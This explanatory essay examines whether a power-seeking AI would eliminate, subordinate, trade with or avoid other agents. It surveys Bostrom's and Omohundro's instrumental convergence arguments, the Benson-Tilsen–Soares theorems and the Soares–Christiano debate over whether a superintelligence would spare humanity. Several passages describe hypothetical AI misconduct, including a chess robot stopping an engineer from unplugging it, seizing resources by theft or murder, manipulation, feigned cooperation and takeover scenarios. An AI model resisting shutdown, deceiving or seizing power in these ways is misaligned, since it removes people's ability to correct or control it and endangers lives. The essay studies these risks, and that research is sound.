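# Would a power-seeking agent eliminate, subordinate or cooperate with other agents?

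## Instrumental goals and the ways one agent can treat another

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers, such as a person, a state or an AI system. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the thesis between 2007 and 2012 while writing about the dangers of advanced AI, but it applies to any agents that share a world. If they all have reason to gather resources and protect themselves, they will encounter one another. A capable agent might then destroy the others, rule them, trade with them or leave them alone, and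 people who accept the thesis disagree about which it would do.

Suppose one neighbour lives to paint, another wants to sail round the world, and a third wants to see the end of malaria. All three want money and good health, and all three file their tax returns. The tax return is an example from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anyone files for pleasure, but not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of nearly every other goal. A stranger could predict that all three would file without knowing about the painting or the sailing, but could not predict from their shared wish for money whether a given neighbour will earn it, borrow it or steal it.

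### Bostrom's thesis and the five shared goals

Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would raise an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, and gives five:

- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists later can still work for its goal, so it has reason to survive even if it puts no value on its own life.
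- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals. A painter who stopped wanting to paint would paint less.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information lead to better choices, though an agent with good advisers may not need much of either.
- Technological perfection, or better ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy, space and time serve almost any project.

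Resource acquisition is the instrumental goal that most directly leads an agent to what others hold. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips can, after making them, use more resources to count them again and then to check the count, with ever smaller gains in certainty. He adds the condition that getting the extra resources must have no relevant downside for the agent, so resistance from their owners counts against taking them.

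Bostrom's thesis is clearest about situations in which other agents matter least. He predicts unlimited expansion for an agent that faces no significant rivals and has self-replicating spacecraft that take few resources to build. Among agents of similar power, a latecomer may find that others have already secured everything within reach, and Bostrom grants that nobody fully understands how the possible presence of powerful rivals changes the reasoning. He also thinks we can predict the shared goals but not how an agent would pursue them, since a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field) could find plans that would never occur to people.

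Even an agent with no rivals may not pursue every goal that would help it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical paper, separates two claims that Bostrom joins: that reaching certain goals would help an agent, and that the agent will therefore pursue them. A fortune would buy a painter canvas and free time, but the painter won't necessarily give up painting for ten years to earn it.

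Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent agent would not necessarily have kinder goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a highly skilled agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about what is possible, not which goals real AI systems are likely to have, and Bostrom allows that designers might manage to build an AI that values human welfare.

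### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2007) had earlier used economics to reach similar conclusions. *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from change, defend themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

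Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses economics to explain how an agent with circular preferences can be exploited. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and other agents can use such preferences to take its money. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove these flaws before anyone finds them. In Omohundro's account, the limit of this process is an agent that weighs its possible actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals.

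Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot that wants only to win at chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has reason to keep people away from the switch. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that if an engineer keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has reason to stop the engineer permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. It also has reason to get money, because chess books, tutors and computing power would help it win. According to the paper, systems will have a motive to acquire resources that others hold "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

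That list of means begins with trade, and Omohundro gives no rule there for choosing among them. His example, a chess robot, has a motive to hire tutors and a motive to rob banks. Even if the robot had no objection to murder, it would still need a reason to commit it. It would have to compare the gains and drawbacks of each means, and a tutor is more useful alive. Omohundro's remedies would change both the gains and the drawbacks. He wants designers to build in cooperative goals, and he wants laws and enforcement of the kind that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm, which would make theft and murder riskier. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the case for the drives compelling but mainly philosophical, and proved theorems about when an agent would seize resources.

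### Why another agent matters

Another agent can matter to a goal-directed agent because it holds resources, may be a threat, or may be useful. A hermit living on a seam of gold holds resources but threatens nobody. A well-armed neighbour with barren land is only a threat. A doctor who owns nothing worth taking can still be very useful.

These reasons lead to different treatment. Someone who wants the gold has to move the hermit or pay him, but gains nothing from his death itself, unless the resource is his own body, as in some of these arguments. Someone who fears the neighbour can kill him, but can also disarm him, make peace or move away. Only usefulness is a reason to keep the other agent in existence, but it is not a reason to leave it free, and it lasts only until something better is available. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the example of horses, whose numbers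 fell sharply after the invention of the car.

One agent often matters to another in several of these ways at once. Bostrom remarks in a note that humans might be threats to a superintelligence and are certainly physical resources. Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first. Much the same abilities would make people both threatening and useful, so an agent that removes the threat may also lose the benefit.

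### Six ways to treat another agent

Suppose an agent needs copper, and a mining town sits on the only deposit nearby. The mine yields 100 tonnes a year, and the townspeople have to sell 20 of those to feed themselves and replace their tools.

The agent could eliminate the town. Elimination means destroying another agent or the conditions it needs to live, so poisoning the wells would count. The agent then has the whole deposit and nothing more to fear from the townspeople. But it first has to win the fight, then repair the damage and dig the copper without the people who knew the mine. It also cannot undo the choice.

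Subordination means keeping another agent in existence while controlling what it does or taking much of what it produces. Subordinating the town would bring in up to 80 tonnes of copper a year and preserve the miners' skill. But the agent would have to pay for guards, and resentful people would work badly and might revolt. Soares thinks a superintelligence would find it much easier to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival. A commenter on the essay replied that several AI guards per person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. Manipulation is a form of subordination that controls people through false beliefs instead of guards. A single theft is not subordination, because it gets the agent only one load of copper and leaves the town angry and able to lock its gates.

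If the agent has machines that the town wants more than its copper, the two can trade. Neither has to fight, and the miners have good reason to work well. But the agent has to give up the machines, and the town may use them to grow stronger. Each side also needs some assurance that the other will deliver.

Or the agent could look for copper elsewhere. It would then avoid both fighting the town and paying it, but it would have to travel farther and give up the deposit, and the town might later compete with it for another mine. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to AI. If a system had a credible way to build its own infrastructure in space, it could have reason to cooperate with people on Earth in the meantime, because cooperation may get it there faster.

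An indifferent agent digs where it would have dug if the town weren't there, while an avoiding agent changes its route because of the town, though the two can look alike from a distance. The indifferent agent saves the effort of bargaining, guarding or going round, but it also misses what the town might have sold it and fails to see an attack coming. Whether the townspeople survive depends on where the digging leads. At a large enough scale, an indifferent agent eliminates others without intending to. In one of Soares's examples, an AI encloses the sun to collect its energy and the Earth freezes.

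Finally, the two agents could merge their goals into one that gives weight to what each wanted before. This removes the conflict between their goals and lets them pool all their resources. But each must give up part of its original goal, which it has an instrumental reason to preserve (goal-content integrity), and each must be able to check that the other has really changed. Bostrom describes a smaller version, in which an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify this, so that it doesn't miss good deals. A merger can also be unequal. Omohundro expects that defeated systems would accept changes that preserve some of their goals if the alternative was destruction.

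An agent can switch between eliminating, subordinating and cooperating with others. Bostrom imagines a system whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi and that cooperates with people as long as doing so yields more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying them, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". An agent's cooperation now is therefore weak evidence of how it will act later, unless one knows why cooperating served its goals.

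### Decisive strategic advantage

The disadvantages of using force in the mining example all depend on the town being able to resist. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that one agent could impose its will on all others. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as such a lead depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have let an agent conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

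It is unclear whether anyone has ever had such a lead. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion thread on Bostrom's later book, one reader proposed the Spanish in America, where a few hundred men with better technology brought down two empires. Others objected that the Spanish had help from epidemics, hostages and many local allies, though another reader replied that an AI could recruit human factions too. The first reader also suggested the early American monopoly on the atomic bomb, and someone responded that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that building artificial general intelligence would not automatically give the United States or China dominance, because the winner would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

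### Where the positions part

Some writers expect an agent with a decisive advantage to take everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that it would not leave people even the small share of sunlight that reaches this planet. Others think trade, taxation or avoidance would usually serve such an agent better than conquest. A passage in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* appeals to the view of many social scientists that war tends to be costlier and riskier than trade between well-informed parties who can negotiate. Another argument is that other minds are worth more than the matter they are made of, so a capable agent would lose by breaking them up. Some also doubt that shared instrumental goals predict much. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a formal framework to study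 power, roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. He finds some truth in the claim that agents will converge on seeking power, but also that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. He thinks the prediction works better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Much of this disagreement is about the agent's goals, its environment and bargaining. It matters whether the agent wants as much as possible of something or only enough, how patient it is, and whether it cares even slightly about anyone else. The environment determines how much the agent would lose by using force, which depends on how strong the others are, how scarce resources are, and whether rivals are watching. Bargaining is a separate difficulty because the agent and the mining town might both prefer some division of the copper to a fight, but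 still fight if both know that one of them will later be strong enough to break the deal.

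## The case that a powerful agent would take what others have

Extra resources rarely make an agent worse off, because it can ignore any it can't use. So an agent that can get something useful without lasting loss will take it, unless its own goals give it a reason not to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this argument into a mathematical model in 2016, partly to answer people who expected powerful AI systems to be peaceful. The physicist Frank Tipler had said that such systems would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Mark Waser had argued that intelligent systems must become ethical, because cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too. The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect them to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious. The proofs help separate the conclusions that follow from indifference alone from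 those that need further assumptions.

### Regions, resources and indifference

In the model, the universe is a finite set of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The mining town could be one region and an empty hillside another.

The agent also has a set of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on what it has sent there, since it can't drill without a drill. After acting, it gets resources back, which may be more or less than it sent, or just different. Resources can be matter or energy, but also techniques, such as how to smelt copper, that make new actions possible. The model also covers space travel, since the agent can't act in a distant region until it has obtained and used the resources needed to get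 there.

When everything stops, the agent scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. It makes no mistakes and always picks a feasible plan with the highest possible total. Because only the final state counts, delay does not in itself lower the total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. If it is indifferent to the mining town, it scores a busy market day there the same as a heap of ruins. Anything it does in the town is for the sake of some other region.

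### Cheap lunches and the three theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it brings in no resource beyond those the agent put in, and non-null if it brings in at least one new resource. Looting the town's copper is non-null, but so are buying it, filling a bucket from the town's river, and collecting sunlight on a hill nobody uses. If an agent is certain to take a non-null action in a region, it will get something from that region, but the region may be no worse off.

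A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources put into it, and some action yields something new. If the plan needs no resources to begin with, it is a "free lunch". The paper's example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later return that energy. The formal definition is stricter than this example, because every step has to return what went into it. A war that burned fuel and ammunition would not be a cheap lunch, even if it won a large amount of copper. Neither would an ordinary purchase, since the buyer doesn't get the payment back.

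Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to some region. Suppose the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources left idle by one of the agent's optimal plans. Then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in that region. To prove this, take an optimal plan that gets nothing from the region and add the cheap lunch. The agent loses no resources, everything elsewhere goes on as before, and it doesn't care how the region ends up, so the new plan scores the same as the old one. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the new plan, and the theorem shows only that it can't be relied on to stay out. With a free lunch, that conclusion holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere, because a free lunch never competes with another plan for resources.

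Theorem 2 adds the condition that the resources are useful, which makes the agent certain to act in the region. Let u be the highest total score the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. If the cheap lunch would supply what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in the region. A plan that gets nothing from the region can score at most u elsewhere, so it scores less than one that starts with the cheap lunch.

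Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region. Let Δu be the difference in score between the region's best and worst states, which is the most the agent could lose through its actions there. If the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δu, every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in the region. Suppose the town's copper would add 10 points elsewhere. If the town's best and worst states differ by 3 points, the agent is certain to take something. If they differ by 12 points, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent might or might not take something.

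### A worked example

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The agent wants 1s, and how much a 1 is worth to it depends on the region.

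In one example, two regions have four bits each. Region G reads 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point. Region H reads 1010, and the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy. Using G alone, it can burn two of the zeros and spend the energy on changing the other two into 1s, so u = 2. If it burns all four bits of H, leaving XXXX, it gets four units of energy and can change all four zeros in G, so u = 4, which no other plan matches.

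The agent behaves differently once a 1 in H is worth enough to it:

| Worth of a 1 in H | H at the end | Number of 1s in G at the end | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | XXXX | 4 | 4 |
| 1/4 | XXXX | 4 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 1X1X | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1 | 9 |

With a weight of 1/4, the agent cares about H but still burns it, because the best and worst states of H differ by only 4 × 1/4 = 1 point, while burning H gains 2 points in G. Theorem 3 therefore applies, as it does for any weight below 1/2. With a weight of 3/4, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will take something, but the agent still burns the zeros in H, which are worth nothing to it as they stand, and keeps the 1s.

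With a weight of 2, the agent takes no energy from H. It burns three of the zeros in G and spends two of the three units of energy on turning H into 1111. Suppose H has inhabitants who like the pattern 1010. They lose it in every row of the table, including the one where the agent takes nothing from them and spends its own energy on their region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same lesson for people, whose preferences are complicated and have no connection with the agent's. An agent that pushes our region to some extreme is therefore unlikely to satisfy those preferences.

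This depends on the agent caring about the bits. An agent would protect 1010 if it scored H by whether the inhabitants had the pattern they like and gave that enough weight. The general model allows such a goal, though the Bit Universe does not.

### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. Its agent is more or less omniscient, whereas a real agent must rely on rules of thumb and may never find the plan that strips a region of its resources. The agent also exists outside the universe it acts on, so it is hard to represent anything that could kill it.

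The model represents other agents in little detail, which is a more serious limit for predicting how an agent would treat them. It can include them only if the agent has some general way of predicting what its actions will lead to in a region, whoever lives there. The townspeople don't choose anything, and the model treats their response to a theft, like rust, as a fact about how their region changes.

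Because each region responds only to what the agent does in it, the agent can rob one town without the next town hearing of it and locking its gates. The towns can't form an alliance, nobody can march into the agent's home region, and nobody can bargain. Many of the drawbacks of using force against the mining town came from other agents being able to do these things, and the theorems hold in a world where they can't.

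The paper does discuss trade informally. Such an agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Waser's view is reasonable while a machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If the machine gained a decisive strategic advantage, they expect it to do whatever brought in the most, with little regard for whether the environment stayed habitable for people. That is correct given how they define the agent. But whether force would bring in more than trade is an assumption one has to put into the model, and the dispute over comparative advantage (being the party that gives up less of other goods to make a given good) is partly about that assumption.

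Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a reason to think the Earth is worth taking. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it, such as plants, holds on the order of 100 million more. There is far more energy in space, but that doesn't protect the Earth, because an agent can go to the asteroids and strip the Earth as well. Someone who expects it to leave the Earth alone has to show that extracting this energy would use more resources than it would yield. They find that hard to believe, since people have managed to extract enough surplus to live on with much cruder tools.

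### The argument from indifference

Soares makes the same case without the mathematics in *But why would the AI kill us?*, but only for an AI that is truly indifferent to people and all other sentient life. He thinks such an AI would burn the biosphere for fuel, partly because the extra energy would let it think faster or launch its probes sooner. An earlier start would let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. On this view, an AI that cares about nothing on Earth has no reason to give up even a small head start.

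In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea that an AI might get all it wanted and stop. A person's desire for oxygen is satisfied once there is enough to breathe, but the desire for a better world isn't, so someone with both desires will never be fully satisfied. An AI with thousands of goals would likewise never be fully satisfied if just one of them had no limit. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could keep checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might repaint it.

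Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though hardly anyone hates them and many people work to protect them. People want timber and land, and they can take the chimpanzees' land without giving up any of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would not have to give up very much to leave humanity alone. It would still have to give up something, so it would need a reason to do so.

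The comparison with chimpanzees supports this case less than it might seem to. Chimpanzees still exist partly because some people care about them. Humans have mixed and mostly weak feelings about chimpanzees, and have destroyed a lot of their habitat and spared some, so our treatment of them is poor evidence about what a perfectly indifferent species would have done.

### Resources, threats and side effects

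These arguments give an AI several reasons to do things that kill people. In the narrowest sense, an AI kills for resources when people are the resource, or when it can't get the resource while they live. For example, an AI that burned all living matter for fuel would burn people too. But most of what an AI might want on Earth isn't in human bodies, and killing the people who own it is only one way to get it.

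An agent might kill people to remove a threat even if it wanted nothing they own. In the supplement's *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would want to share the universe with as few others like it as possible. People who had built one could build another, and the AI would not control when that happened, so it might have to act before it was really ready. It would also prefer plans that work quickly and leave few decisions to anyone else. They think the same would be true of a group of superintelligences that had agreed to divide everything among themselves, because the group would not want to divide it again with a newcomer.

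This gives the AI a motive only to make people unable to build a rival. Killing them would do that, but taking away their computer chips and monitoring the factories might too. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that the AI might become so strong that no later superintelligence could even inconvenience it, in which case it would not need to stop anyone.

People could also die as a side effect, even if the AI neither wanted their resources nor feared them. The supplement's example is an AI that would be content with a few solar systems. It would still start on Earth, and using up the Earth first may be its most direct way to reach the rest. Soares's example was an AI that encloses the sun. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares's post, finds it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate.

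A weak AI has the strongest motive to kill people, because they are the greatest threat to it. As it gets stronger, that motive weakens, but its industry grows and the side effects become deadlier.

### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano thought Soares had left out the numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He thought the biggest drawback of sparing people would be delay, since keeping the Earth habitable might slow an AI's expansion by something like a month. The energy in the biosphere was negligible by comparison. The danger from human resistance was also negligible once the AI was very powerful, because it could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to below one in a billion.

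Christiano argued that the gain from taking what people have would be so small that even a tiny preference about whether they live or die would outweigh it. He estimated a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and thought most societies would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would be completely indifferent to the civilisation that built it.

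This is consistent with Theorem 3. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and everything it can get without touching the Earth is worth 1. If the Earth's resources would add a billionth to that, the theorem applies only if Δu, the most the AI cares about what happens on Earth, is less than a billionth. Soares assumed that Δu = 0, while Christiano claims that Δu is probably above the threshold.

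If the AI could reach several billion galaxies, giving up a billionth of them would mean giving up a few whole galaxies for the sake of one planet. Someone who always gives a thousandth of their income to a cause will give more as they get richer, but someone who would pay up to five dollars to save a tree will still pay only five dollars after winning the lottery. If an AI's concern for people is like the wish to save the tree, it could be real and still be far too small, because Δu is fixed while the gain grows with how much the AI can reach. Christiano's examples suggest that people often spend by share, at least when the shares are tiny. AI systems may or may not be like people in this way.

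Soares replied that he had been arguing only about an indifferent AI, and that indifference was only one part of the case that everyone would die. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But an AI that acted on that concern might build an improved copy of what it cared about, which he did not count as sparing us.

### The share of sunlight that falls on Earth

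In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that builds a shell round the sun to capture its light, and worked out how much it would lose by leaving a hole for the Earth. Seen from the sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6.4 million metres at a distance d of about 150 billion metres. The area of the disc is πr², and the sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², so the share that hits the Earth is r²/(4d²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a little under half a billionth.

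Yudkowsky then applied the same share to the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which comes to $77.18. Arnault will not send you $77.18 just because he is rich. It would not help if he liked giving money away at random, because he could make only a little over two billion gifts of that size, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend the money on.

This argument is a good answer to the people Yudkowsky wrote it for, who had said that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. An owner who can easily afford a gift may still not want to give it. The argument doesn't answer Christiano, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that everything depends on whether he wants to.

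Yudkowsky's figure falls inside Christiano's range, even though his is for a permanent loss of sunlight and Christiano's is mostly for a delay. Yudkowsky also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everyone's body going, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food and keeping people warm would take much more, but an AI could still keep people alive with far less energy than it would lose through the hole in its shell. Both sides therefore agree that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing people, but they disagree about whether it would want to.

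### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares take up that disagreement in the supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They imagine an AI that picks up millions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for free people to get what they want, and devotes a billionth of the universe to that preference. They doubt that this would go well. The AI's other preferences would interfere, just as a person who loves nature might still want to remove its parasites. The AI could also interpret the preference in many ways. It might grant every human request until someone asked for the end of humanity, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

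Christiano had already addressed a version of this in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He was talking about caring what existing weak agents themselves want, rather than having some use for creatures of that type. He wrote that if people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the plan, most people would try something else. A helper who can ask someone what they want doesn't need a complete theory of what is good for them to avoid murdering them. Soares doubted that even humans have this attitude. He wrote that he might pay five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could also lead them to learn the meaning of friendship.

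Christiano is more convincing here, since leaving someone alone takes much less understanding than improving their life. But this matters only if the AI has that sort of concern, and humans are the only minds at that level we have been able to study. Another commenter suggested that an AI with a trillionth of a preference for respecting weak agents might also have a trillionth of a preference for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences that conflict with ours, and objected only to the claim that it would kill people out of indifference.

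Ryan Greenblatt worked through the same considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which is about misaligned AI systems, meaning ones whose goals differ from those their makers intended. He agrees with Soares that such systems would kill everyone if they had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, and with Christiano that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. But a small motive to keep people alive might not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it valued. Several AIs might be racing to expand, so that any of them that stopped to protect people would lose a large share to the others. Or the AI might never act on the motive, as people and organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities.

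Greenblatt guesses an 85% chance of at least a small motive and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and suffices. A commenter who found the argument's structure reasonable put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15%, and neither estimate is based on measurements.

A small motive to spare people also protects them much less during the takeover itself. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for people would not give up a tenth of its chance of winning. Including deaths during the takeover, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25%, and he expects about half of all people to die. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict among powerful AIs. Expanding a few days sooner hardly matters to the AIs as a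 group, but it could decide which one gets most of the resources.

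## The case that trade, taxation or avoidance would pay better

An agent that doesn't care about other agents would still leave them alive if it got more from them alive than dead, or if removing them took more effort than it was worth. On these grounds, several people have argued that even a wholly selfish superintelligence would trade with humanity, tax it or avoid it. If they are right, it matters much less whether such a system would have the tiny preference for sparing people that Soares and Christiano debated.

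### Cooperation as a shared instrumental goal

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of a 2007 book on machine ethics, J. Storrs Hall expected advanced AI systems to behave better than people do. He thought that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term, and that a smarter agent is more likely to see this. An AI may also live indefinitely, which gives it a long future to protect and gives others a very long time to discover any crime it commits.

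In a lecture on the same theme, Hall relied on tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between small computer programs. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player does better in a single round by cheating, whatever the other player does. The more successful programs got more copies in the next generation, and over many generations cooperative programs took over. They did well because they cooperated with one another while the cheats cheated each other. Hall concluded that a self-interested AI might want to be moral for its own good. But he also said that the nicer programs "get eaten alive" if they are put back into the early population of cheats.

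Mark Waser made a similar argument in 2008 against Omohundro, who had predicted that AI systems would pursue resources like human sociopaths unless they had explicit goals to the contrary. Waser (2014) restates the argument in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, pointing out that humans are intelligent and pursue goals, yet most are not sociopaths. He argues that any agent with enough foresight will realise that disregard for others works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

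Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, objected that some agents have nothing to fear from a revolt. They considered three ways greater intelligence might make an agent kinder: kindness might be useful to it, it might have a lasting kind disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They thought none of these was likely enough to rely on unless designers deliberately brought it about.

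Waser argued that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually win even in an AI that nobody can threaten. That gives the AI a reason to want other minds around, but not necessarily human ones. Waser also conceded that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. By 2014 he was not relying on self-interest alone, but also wanted designers to give AI systems moral emotions that the systems couldn't edit, including an aversion to being without peers.

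The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already suggested a narrower version of Waser's claim in *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008). He agreed that ethical behaviour might be an attractor, meaning a state that a society tends to settle into once it gets close, but he expected this only among agents of roughly equal ability. If one group were far more capable than another, he thought the members of each group would probably treat each other ethically, while the stronger group exploited the weaker. Human oppressors have reason to fear a revolt because the people under them are about as able as they are, but a far more capable AI might have no such reason.

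Waser replied in the comments that slavery ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves never had drastically lower ability than their owners, so slavery couldn't test the claim. The example is doubtful anyway, since slaveholders in the American South fought a war to keep slavery. Hall had also allowed that gaps in ability might be much larger among AI systems than among people, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to cooperate. So the threat of retaliation protects people only while they can retaliate. After that, a selfish agent needs another reason to keep them, and the reason usually given is what they produce.

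### Comparative advantage

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. What matters is comparative advantage, or who gives up less to make each good. Hall used this to argue that AI systems will always gain by trading with people, however productive they become. Stuart Armstrong tested the idea with some numbers in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*:

| | Energy to make a hamburger | Energy to make a cat video | Hamburgers given up to make one video |
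| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI is far better at both tasks. But each video it makes uses energy that could have made four hamburgers, while the person gives up only one hamburger per video. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in videos, and both sides gain if the AI trades between one and four hamburgers for each video.

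Suppose one video trades for two hamburgers. The person uses 10,000 joules to make a video and gets two hamburgers that would have taken them 20,000 joules to make, saving 10,000 joules. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make, saving 10 joules.

However, the person used 10,000 joules to make that video, and with the same energy the AI could have made 500 videos or 2,000 hamburgers. Trading saves the AI 10 joules, while taking the person's energy would gain it 10,000, a thousand times as much. The AI prefers trading with the person to ignoring them, but it would much rather take their energy.

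Armstrong adds that if the person could make 100 videos a day and the world lasted only that day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. At those odds, the attempt yields one video on average. But this leaves out the trade the AI would lose by attacking. Buying the 100 videos would save it 1,000 joules, and seizing the energy would gain it a million, so an attack would need about a one in 1,000 chance of success to beat a day's trading. It would need better odds still if the person could hit back. The AI would still be accepting very long odds, and Armstrong's conclusion stands: comparative advantage makes an AI trade with people who already have some protection, but it doesn't protect them.

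If the person in the example could sell energy, the AI would give up to 2,000 hamburgers for 10,000 joules, but it will never give more than four for the video. Anyone with that choice would sell energy instead of making videos. The person's wealth comes almost entirely from what they own, not from their work, so how well they do depends almost entirely on whether the AI respects their ownership.

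Armstrong gives several reasons why strong countries often trade with weak ones instead of invading them. Countries rarely have an advantage in everything, and hardly ever one as extreme as a superintelligence might have over humans. Most of what an invader might want is in the population and the infrastructure, which take time and effort to rebuild and bring under control. Wars damage both sides, and a government has to persuade its own public to fight. World Bank figures that Hall quotes support the point about population. In high-income countries, land and other natural resources make up about 2% of wealth per person. About 80% is intangible, including education, skills and institutions, which an army would have trouble seizing. This intangible wealth is valuable to a conqueror who needs skilled people, but a superintelligence that could do all the work itself might want only the land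 and natural resources.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, and because they may not be able to keep a promise for five minutes. Ants could do plenty of things for us, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, keeping other insects off crops, finding leaks in walls, or leaving the kitchen when asked. We can't get most of this by force, because killing ants doesn't clean pipes. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 of food a day, for which it could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humanity often point out that we don't trade with ants, but an AI could talk to us, so the same obstacle to trade would not exist.

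The argument shows that a large difference in intelligence doesn't rule out trade. But Grace grants that AI may eventually be better than people at everything, whereas ants can reach places we can't. One reply to her added another condition for trade, that nobody can build something that does the ants' job with fewer resources.

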